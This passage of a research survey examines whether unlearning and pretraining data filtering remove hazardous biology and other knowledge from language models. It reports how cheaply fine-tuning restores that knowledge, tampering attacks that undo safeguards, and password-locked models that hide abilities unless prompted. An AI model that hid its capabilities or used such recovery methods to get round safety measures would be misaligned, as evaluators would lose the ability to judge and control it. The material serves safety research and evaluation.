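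The researchers also fine-tuned the models in the same way on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. For comparison, they included models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking, which is related to RMU, trains a small set of added weights so that a model's activations on hazardous text point in directions unrelated to the original ones. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

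This result helps to interpret the finding that Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's biology score by training it on ten retain-set samples. A much larger amount of harmless text had no effect on models that had barely encountered the missing facts. If an unlearned model's score rises sharply after training on harmless text, that is therefore good evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights, as long as the training has not simply repaired a broken model.

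### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered topics. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they had kept their general reading ability.

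Circuit breaking protects against this better than filtering, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. Models with both safeguards resisted the open-book questions. But no model resisted when the researchers fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

The practical danger depends on what the prompt adds. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it without the model. A capable model could still do more with the passage than its user could, for example by combining it with other sources. Multiple-choice questions do not test this. In a test of removal, if the prompt contains a fact, a correct answer does not show that the weights store it.

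### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject from training data, since a page about farming may contain two sentences about disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of the rest of biology.

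The study filtered medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. With removal, the tokens are also replaced with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{filtered}}{C_{unfiltered}},$$

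where $C_{filtered}$ is the computing used to train the filtered model and $C_{unfiltered}$ is the amount that brings unfiltered training to the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. It grew with model size for both, because unfiltered models improved faster at medicine as they grew.

The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than it looks because it seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the range of the unfiltered models. In these experiments, the training text grew in proportion to the model, so computation grew roughly with the square of the model's size. The largest model was 30 times the size of the smallest and would have used about 900 times as much computation.

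The loss also makes a token-filtered model look somewhat more ignorant than it is, because the model has had no practice in producing medical words. Rathi and Radford recognised this problem and also tested their models with multiple-choice exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable drop on subjects outside biology and medicine.

A linear probe on the filtered models' activations distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one on the unfiltered model, and the difference was smaller in larger models. The filtered models did worse at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A probe that detects only a topic can therefore succeed on a model that was kept from learning about that topic.

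Finally, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned all the models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model's loss, using the learning rate that got there fastest. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model of the same size. The model with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with document filtering only 1.5 times. The slowdown of several thousand times in pretraining was therefore much smaller in fine-tuning. At the start of fine-tuning, the model can already process and produce general text, and mostly lacks one subject's vocabulary and facts.

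### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering needs accurate labels, and nobody can label hundreds of billions of tokens perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative, selective gradient masking, in which developers let the model train on the unwanted subject but try to control where the model stores what it learns.

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. Training then follows a different rule for each of three kinds of text:

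- **Text confidently labelled as the unwanted subject** changes only the reserved parameters. The training program computes all the updates, then sets those for every other parameter to zero.
- **Text confidently labelled as acceptable** passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Uncertain text** trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

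After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Skipping this step gives a second model that keeps the knowledge, and a company could offer that model to trusted users.

The method can cope with some missed labels because, once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes them and not the others. Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all the models are tiny.

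The relearning experiment compared masking with two filters, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on an even mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model.

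To catch up, the RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology text, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and both the strictly filtered model and the one with deleted parameters needed 92 million. The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, or 3.7 per cent of its 3.7 billion tokens. The strictly filtered model needed about two-thirds of that amount, and the RMU model needed about a tenth.

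| Experiment | Model | Tokens needed, as a multiple of RMU's |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Document filtering | 1.5 |
| | Loss masking | 3 |
| | Token removal | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Weak filtering | 6.5 |
| | Strict filtering | 7 |
| | Selective gradient masking | 7 |

The RMU model needed 13 million tokens to learn Wikipedia's biology, and a model that had not trained on the biology articles needed about seven times as much text. This comparison shows that the RMU model had a large head start, which the 13 million figure alone could not show. The most natural explanation is that RMU left knowledge in the weights. The head start is even clearer in the medical experiment, where the RMU model began with a far higher loss than the filtered models and still caught up first.

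The size of the head start depends on the baseline. In the medical experiment, it is only 1.5-fold against document filtering, but the document-filtered models had seen a lot of medicine in passing, so they are a poor stand-in for models that never learned any. Someone using that baseline might conclude that RMU had removed nearly everything.

The result for the deleted parameters needs a small correction because masking left the model slightly worse on general subjects, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly. The loss was equivalent to 5 or 6 per cent of its training computing. Shilov and colleagues also compared the model with filtered models whose training they stopped early, so that all performed equally well on general text. In the later part of relearning, the masked model recovered much like the weakly filtered one. The capability is therefore about as hard to restore as in a filtered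 model, but there is little reason to think it harder.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Masking has to start at the beginning of pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose model is already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the three models used in the paper, has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight at a time.

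The REX method adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that are much more active on hazardous text than on general text. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones. Extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

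These models had been exposed to the hazardous material, because the original experts learned it in pretraining. The WMDP biology scores, in per cent, show how much of it remained. The last two rows give scores after 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training with the life sciences removed.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
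| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Light RMU added | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Then fine-tuned with the new experts attached, and these deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Or fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row. On Qwen3.5, the same training raised the score of a model unlearned with RMU alone from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, so REX kept far more of its effect than RMU alone did. But only the developer, who holds the deleted experts, can use that procedure. Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them, so the last row is a better guide to that case.

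In that row, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 return almost exactly to the scores they had before the RMU step. Ordinary training seems to have undone RMU and left the deletion in place. For these two models, then, deleting the experts had a lasting but partial effect, and most of the remaining drop in scores was suppression. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not improve after harmless fine-tuning, although that training used different text.

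### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities did the most complete filtering so far, in a study of protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids much as a text model predicts words. Databases label each protein by the organism it comes from, so a filter can be much more precise than one for web text.

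Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the sequences. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, and this effect increased with model size. Their performance on other proteins barely changed.

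The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed from the training data, until each model predicted a held-out group of those proteins as well as the unfiltered model of the same size did. The table gives the computing this took in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Most entries are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

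| Parameters | Computing needed to recover (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

For the largest model, this takes 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used to train AI models, and costs 47 to 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. Larger models needed more tokens to recover, although the researchers had expected them to need fewer. They learned faster at each step, but filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this larger gap outweighed the faster learning.

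Maiwald and colleagues note that their result conflicts with that of Rathi and Radford, who found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a proportion of their pretraining. In the protein study, the proportion rose with model size. The two groups scaled their training differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, about 30 times as much for the largest as for the smallest. If the number of fine-tuning tokens needed had risen tenfold over that range, the proportion would still have fallen by two-thirds. The protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, so the proportion rises whenever the number of fine-tuning tokens needed rises.

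The evidence for a rise among the largest protein models is also weak. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing the larger model's computing range by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which overlaps the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens. The increase from 150 to 650 million parameters is too large for computing per token to explain. Each model also comes from a single training run, so the trend relative to pretraining remains uncertain, although the rise in total computing is clear.

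Even a model that has never seen a subject can therefore learn it cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. That is consistent with the size of the attack, which used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of what the model saw in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* itself says that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

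They expect data to be the harder obstacle. Building the WMDP questions and their accompanying text cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless proxy. This argument is reasonable for laboratory knowledge that few people have written down, but weaker for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. The estimate of $47 to $79 leaves out the cost of finding and preparing data.

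### Leaks, inference and missing background

No filtered model is a perfect example of absence, because filters miss some documents. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* missed about 2 per cent of its targets in testing, and the main training run used 410 million documents, so even a low error rate can let many through. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

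They also deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, and even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A model whose developer filtered only the last stage of training would therefore be a poor baseline.

Larger models may learn more from the material a filter misses. Filtering worked better on larger models in these experiments, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a subject from a few examples. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the warning remains untested at the scale of those leading models.

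A model can also work out part of a missing subject from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by having their largest models rank variants of a protein and comparing the rankings with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning the filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins raised its average rank correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral proteins, the same training closed 33 per cent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, so inference did not replace the missing data. Still, a similar rise in an unlearned model would not by itself show that it had stored anything about viruses.

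Test scores can rise even when the new text is false. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the filtered papers with incorrect biology, hoping that training on the errors would make the true facts harder to learn. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text helped the models exploit the wording of the questions. Phi-1.5 may have improved for a similar reason on questions about authors it had not been trained on.

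Leaks and inference make a baseline learn faster than a model that truly lacked the knowledge. Filters that remove too much slow it down, because a model that has lost ordinary biology must learn that background as well as the hazardous part. An unlearned model usually keeps the background, which may explain some of its head start over a filtered model. Excess filtering probably had little effect in the Wikipedia experiment, because removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology raised the number of tokens needed for recovery only from 85 to 92 million.

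## Why knowledge returns quickly after probes lose it

An unlearned model often relearns knowledge much faster than a model that never had it, even when probes cannot find that knowledge. There are four main explanations. Unlearning may block a route that many facts share. It may leave the fact-specific parts of the activations intact. It may change the weights so little that a few training steps can reverse the change. Or the model may rebuild the lost facts from related knowledge it retained.

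### A fact stored in two weights

Suppose that a tiny network multiplies its input, 1, by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. The right output is 1, and the trained network has $a = b = 1$. Unlearning sets $a$ to zero. Everything the network computes from then on is zero, so no probe can find the fact, but $b$ is still 1. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

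$$\Delta a = \eta\,(1-ab)\,b, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(1-ab)\,a.$$

With $\eta = 1$, the first update raises $a$ by 1 and leaves $b$ alone, which restores the output completely. A never-exposed network might start with both weights at 0.01. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so at first both only double at each step, and the output takes seven updates to pass 0.95.

Now suppose that the network stores many yes-or-no facts, each in its own weight $b_i$ of 1 or −1, and that they all share $a$, so the output for fact $i$ is $ab_i$. Setting $a$ to zero makes every output zero, and one update on any single fact restores them all. If unlearning instead sets every $b_i$ to zero, one update still restores a fact, but only the one in the training data. In this case the facts are gone, and relearning is quick only because $a$ is intact. A model that had never seen these facts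 but had learned others of the same kind would also have a working $a$, and would learn them just as quickly.

### A blocked route that many facts share

If unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, retraining the model on a few of those facts should also restore others left out of the retraining. Deeb and Roger found this for facts learned in pretraining, and Łucki and colleagues restored most of a model's biology score by training on ten samples from the retain set.

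Before most work on unlearning in language models, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared exactly once more than "a", so a model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. The fine-tuned models stopped giving the count of "a", but a linear probe could still read it. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability. Jain and colleagues called such a small, local change a "wrapper" around an intact capability.

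They also trained models to stop putting plot twists in children's stories, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the three models that started from the same level.

| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
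| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so the samples were probably very small. But the training loss shows the same pattern. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models' loss fell to a level that the never-exposed model did not reach.

A more direct test is to remove the block. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, for ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning. They taught a transformer facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it only on facts about new people. The answers to the new facts came from a different part of the vocabulary than the answers to some of the old ones. The model's recall of those old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training continued, although they never reappeared in the data.

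A simplified model explains the collapse. Each fact has a key, which represents the question:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ belongs to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. Training on a new fact moves an old fact's activations in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about $\alpha$ for every pair. If $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' activations, every old fact's activations therefore move at the same rate:

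$$\dot{h} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}.$$

This common shift makes the new answers score highest but largely preserves the differences between the old facts. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on new facts, and removed only the largest single direction from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the facts the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit could not have taught the model the old facts, so this is good evidence that one shared change can hide many of them. Unlearning also suppresses many answers at once and could cause a similar shift, but they did not test any unlearning methods.

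### Directions that unlearning leaves alone

Xiao and colleagues describe the shared part of a model's activations through principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. For a direction $v_k$, the share of the unlearning that retraining reverses is

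$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a positive constant. The approximation comes from treating the network as linear in its weights. Under this approximation, when retraining has reversed 95 per cent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

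Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, so the facts may survive in the minor ones, where Xiao and colleagues think the network stores what is specific to each example. Retraining would then only have to repair the dominant directions. This is a more specific version of the shared-route explanation, and it also predicts that unlearning will last longer if it avoids the dominant directions.

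To test this, they excluded equal numbers of dominant, middle-ranking or random directions from the unlearning loss. Excluding the dominant ones gave the lowest accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions after retraining, at 31.6 per cent, compared with 36.9 for middle-ranking directions and 37.6 for random ones. In biology the figures were 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7. The order is as predicted, but each held-out set was a fifth of fewer than 785 questions, so chance could explain gaps of this size. The cybersecurity models differed more in how much accuracy they gained from retraining. The model that excluded dominant directions gained 5.7 points, while the other two gained 17.4 and 17.7, partly because they started at about 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

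### Closeness in weight space

Unlearning usually changes the weights so little that rounding them can undo it. If models relearn quickly because their weights stay close to the originals, models whose weights end up further away should be harder to restore.

Researchers measure closeness in two ways. One is the ordinary (L2) distance between two sets of weights. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns what lies between them. It mixes the two sets in varying proportions,

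$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and measures the loss of each mixture. The models are linearly connected if

$$L(\theta(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(\theta_0) + t\,L(\theta_1)$$

for every $t$. A rise above this line is a barrier, meaning that the mixtures are worse than the models at either end. Earlier work on image classifiers suggests that connected models tend to rely on similar internal mechanisms.

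Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used both measures on image classifiers. They made networks forget 500 images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, all unusual because a network recognises typical aeroplanes whether or not it has trained on them. After unlearning, accuracy on these images was around 50 per cent, about the same as for a network retrained without them. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised accuracy on the forgotten images to nearly 100 per cent for several methods, including SCRUB, but the retrained network stayed near 50 per cent.

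SCRUB had moved the weights only a short distance and left no barrier. Networks whose weights moved further generally resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise to every weight before repairing the network on the retain set, and directly rewarding distance from the original weights. Both worked much better than earlier methods but reduced accuracy somewhat on new images. Another method created a barrier without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less well, so distance predicted resistance better than the presence of a barrier did.

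How far a network's weights move cannot by itself determine how quickly the network relearns. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes or how it learns. Many such swaps could move the weights far from their original values, yet the network would relearn at exactly the same speed. Distance is useful only as a sign that training has overwritten something, as random noise probably does.

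In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) mixed the weights of original and unlearned language models to trace a path from one to the other. Forgetting built up unevenly, and the mixtures behaved much like the original for a long way along the path. On the MUSE benchmark, they stopped reciting text before they stopped answering questions about it. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later, but they report no relearning tests along the path, so the later stage may only be stronger suppression.

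They also found that, on measures of forgetting, only NPO was smoothly connected to a retrained model. This suggests most methods reach low scores differently from retraining, but a smooth connection doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In Kaleem's tests on other models, facts unlearned with NPO were still easy to relearn.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

The length of training affects how far the weights move and what knowledge the model loses. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output. But they could interpret those rules in their input, and their activations represented the rules as before, until fine-tuning had run for orders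 of magnitude more steps.

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of movement. A consistent push changes the output and moves the weights in proportion to $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps. Random variation between batches of training data slowly erodes the representations, but it partly cancels out, so it moves the weights only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time to suppression but quadruple the time to real loss. Results at three learning rates fitted both predictions. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delayed the loss and could prevent it.

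They found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. If French text returned to the training data around then, the model recovered the language immediately, but once its representations had deteriorated, it relearned much more slowly. Short unlearning runs at low learning rates may likewise end after the model stops expressing the knowledge but before it loses it. This explains why probes may still read knowledge from the activations of a model that no longer expresses it, but not why relearning is fast when probes fail. In those cases, unlearning must also have disturbed the activations, as RMU does.

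### Forgetting that relearning does not reverse

Stronger unlearning can make recovery fail, though not always because the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent to apply 100 removal requests in turn to Yi-6B, then fine-tuned the model on all the forgotten text. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. Drift is the average distance that each layer's activations moved in the plane of their two main directions.

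| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned (%) | Forget set, relearned (%) | Retain set, unlearned (%) | Retain set, relearned (%) | Drift after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 |

The forget-set scores alone don't show whether the models recovered the knowledge or learned it again, because the models trained on that text. The retain-set scores are more informative because, at the two lower learning rates, they returned almost to their original level without any training on the retain set. One would expect this if unlearning had blocked something that both sets use. At the highest learning rate, neither set of scores recovered, but the model had also lost its general ability, so unlearning had not removed the knowledge selectively.

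Xu and colleagues found that large drift, measured before any relearning, predicted a failure to recover. In this experiment, though, drift only distinguished one ruined model from two recoverable ones.

They also describe one case as "seemingly irreversible" without such widespread damage. Using a method that updates only influential weights, they lowered accuracy to 37.8 per cent on the forget set and 55.9 per cent on the retain set. Fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised the forget-set score only to 46.9 per cent. But this attack was weaker because it used none of the forgotten text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

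### Rebuilding facts from related knowledge

If a model rebuilds lost facts from the related knowledge it kept, a model that has the same related knowledge but never saw those facts should learn them from the same training. The retrained image classifier did not, although it had seen every retained image. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models also gained nothing from training on harmless text. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses the same kind of control for models of knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. It gives a retrained model the same update as the unlearned one.

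The TOFU experiment by Yoon and colleagues also counts against rebuilding. Other facts about the forgotten authors are the most obvious material for rebuilding, but they did less to restore names than questions about different authors did.

Related knowledge helps models learn, as it helped the filtered protein models. But it also helps a never-exposed model, so it cannot explain why an unlearned model learns faster than that model does.

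### Copying the outputs into a new model

The clearest test gives two models the same behaviour but different weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to forget. They trained a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained two student models to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities, a method called distillation. One student started from the weights of the bilingual model, and the other from random weights.

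Both students came to match the never-exposed model almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the student that had started from the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the one that had started from random weights, which learned at about the same speed as the never-exposed model. The same thing happened when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

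The two students had the same outputs and showed the same retained knowledge, so neither the outputs nor the retained knowledge can explain the difference in speed. The advantage must come from the inherited weights. This is strong evidence against rebuilding as the main explanation, and it shows that even perfectly imitating a never-exposed model's outputs doesn't prove removal. It doesn't separate the other three explanations, because a student with random weights lacks the old route, the leftover minor components and the closeness to the original. The experiment by Palit and colleagues favours a shared route, though only for ordinary fine-tuning.

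Distillation also works when the teacher is an ordinary unlearned model. Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, and with each one, a student that started from random weights relearned more slowly than its teacher. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the forgotten problems right and only 62 per cent of the retained ones, while the best teacher got 1.3 per cent and 80 per cent.

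Training a new student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and using distillation to repair it:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. Higher values of $\alpha$ gave more resistance to relearning but took more computing to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

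The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. For the WMDP benchmark, Lee and colleagues took Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. They then repaired the model with 0.015 per cent as much text as it had seen in pretraining. It relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly than models that had undergone unlearning alone. However, its MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Each weight also kept three quarters of its value before repair, so the experiment did not test a fresh student on hazardous knowledge.

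## Testing for a capability by training the model to show it

A person's birth city is a single stored answer, so a researcher can test whether a given layer contains it. To find the mistake in a failed laboratory protocol, however, the model has to read the protocol, recall what each reagent does, compare the expected result with the actual one, and judge which step best explains the difference. It may do this differently for different protocols, so there may be no single pattern of activations that corresponds to the ability.

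A capability can also change a lot when each of its parts changes only a little. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete about 35 per cent of its attempts. If each step becomes 99 per cent reliable, it will complete about 90 per cent. A probe for any one step would show only a modest difference between the two models.

In their position paper on what "unlearning" should mean, Yoon and colleagues define a derived capability as one that a model gained from training on the forget set but that extends beyond the examples there. They imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The company could later make its model fail on those problems, but the model might still be better at mathematics because it trained on the solutions. They recommend testing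 the model on new kinds of problems and fine-tuning it to see whether the skill returns. If a model retrained without the solutions does equally well on the new problems, solving them doesn't show that unlearning failed.

Such a retrained model seldom exists for hazardous capabilities, so evaluators tend to ask the simpler question of how well a model can do a task after being trained to do it.

### From training data to a lower bound

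Fine-tuning elicitation usually has four steps.

1. Collect tasks that represent the capability, and set some aside for testing.
2. Choose what the model will learn from. It can imitate demonstrations, which are worked examples of good answers. Or it can make its own attempts and receive a reward for good ones, which is reinforcement learning.
3. Fine-tune the model, trying several training settings.
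4. Measure its performance on the tasks set aside.

Let $s(T(\theta))$ be the test score of a model with weights $\theta$ after training procedure $T$. Evaluators try some of the procedures that an attacker could afford, so

$$\max_{T\,\in\,\text{tried}} s(T(\theta)) \;\le\; \max_{T\,\in\,\text{affordable}} s(T(\theta)).$$

They measure the left side but want to know the right side. Apart from luck in the test sample, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do after training within that budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about AI evaluations in general and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

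### Abilities hidden behind a password

To find out how well this method works, researchers need models that they know have a particular ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the results with the models' performance when given the password.

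Exhibiting a capability is different from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. If the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, a good translation doesn't count as evidence that the model can translate French.

A single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance in code and mathematics. Restoring performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one locked subject usually restored the others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

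The method failed in several situations:

- **Poor demonstrations.** When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap.
- **Demonstrations the model could not imitate well.** On explaining the errors in a piece of code, training on reference explanations never restored full performance. Training on answers from the model that had taught the locked model its hidden skill did.
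- **Rewards without successes.** In one form of reinforcement learning, each round generated 640 answers and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the lost performance on code, but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. A model locked into producing random tokens never improved.

Most of these models were easy to unlock, perhaps because their makers had trained the strong behaviour into them shortly before hiding it. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that success on an easily unlocked model may show only that the lock was weak. The failures are therefore more useful than the successes. If training on poor demonstrations misses much of an ability even in these models,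 it could miss more in a model where the ability is better hidden.

### How well fine-tuning predicts other attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six altered activations or weights, for example by pruning or fine-tuning. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy for the original model and for the best version from each of four unlearning methods.

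| Model | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best attack on activations or weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

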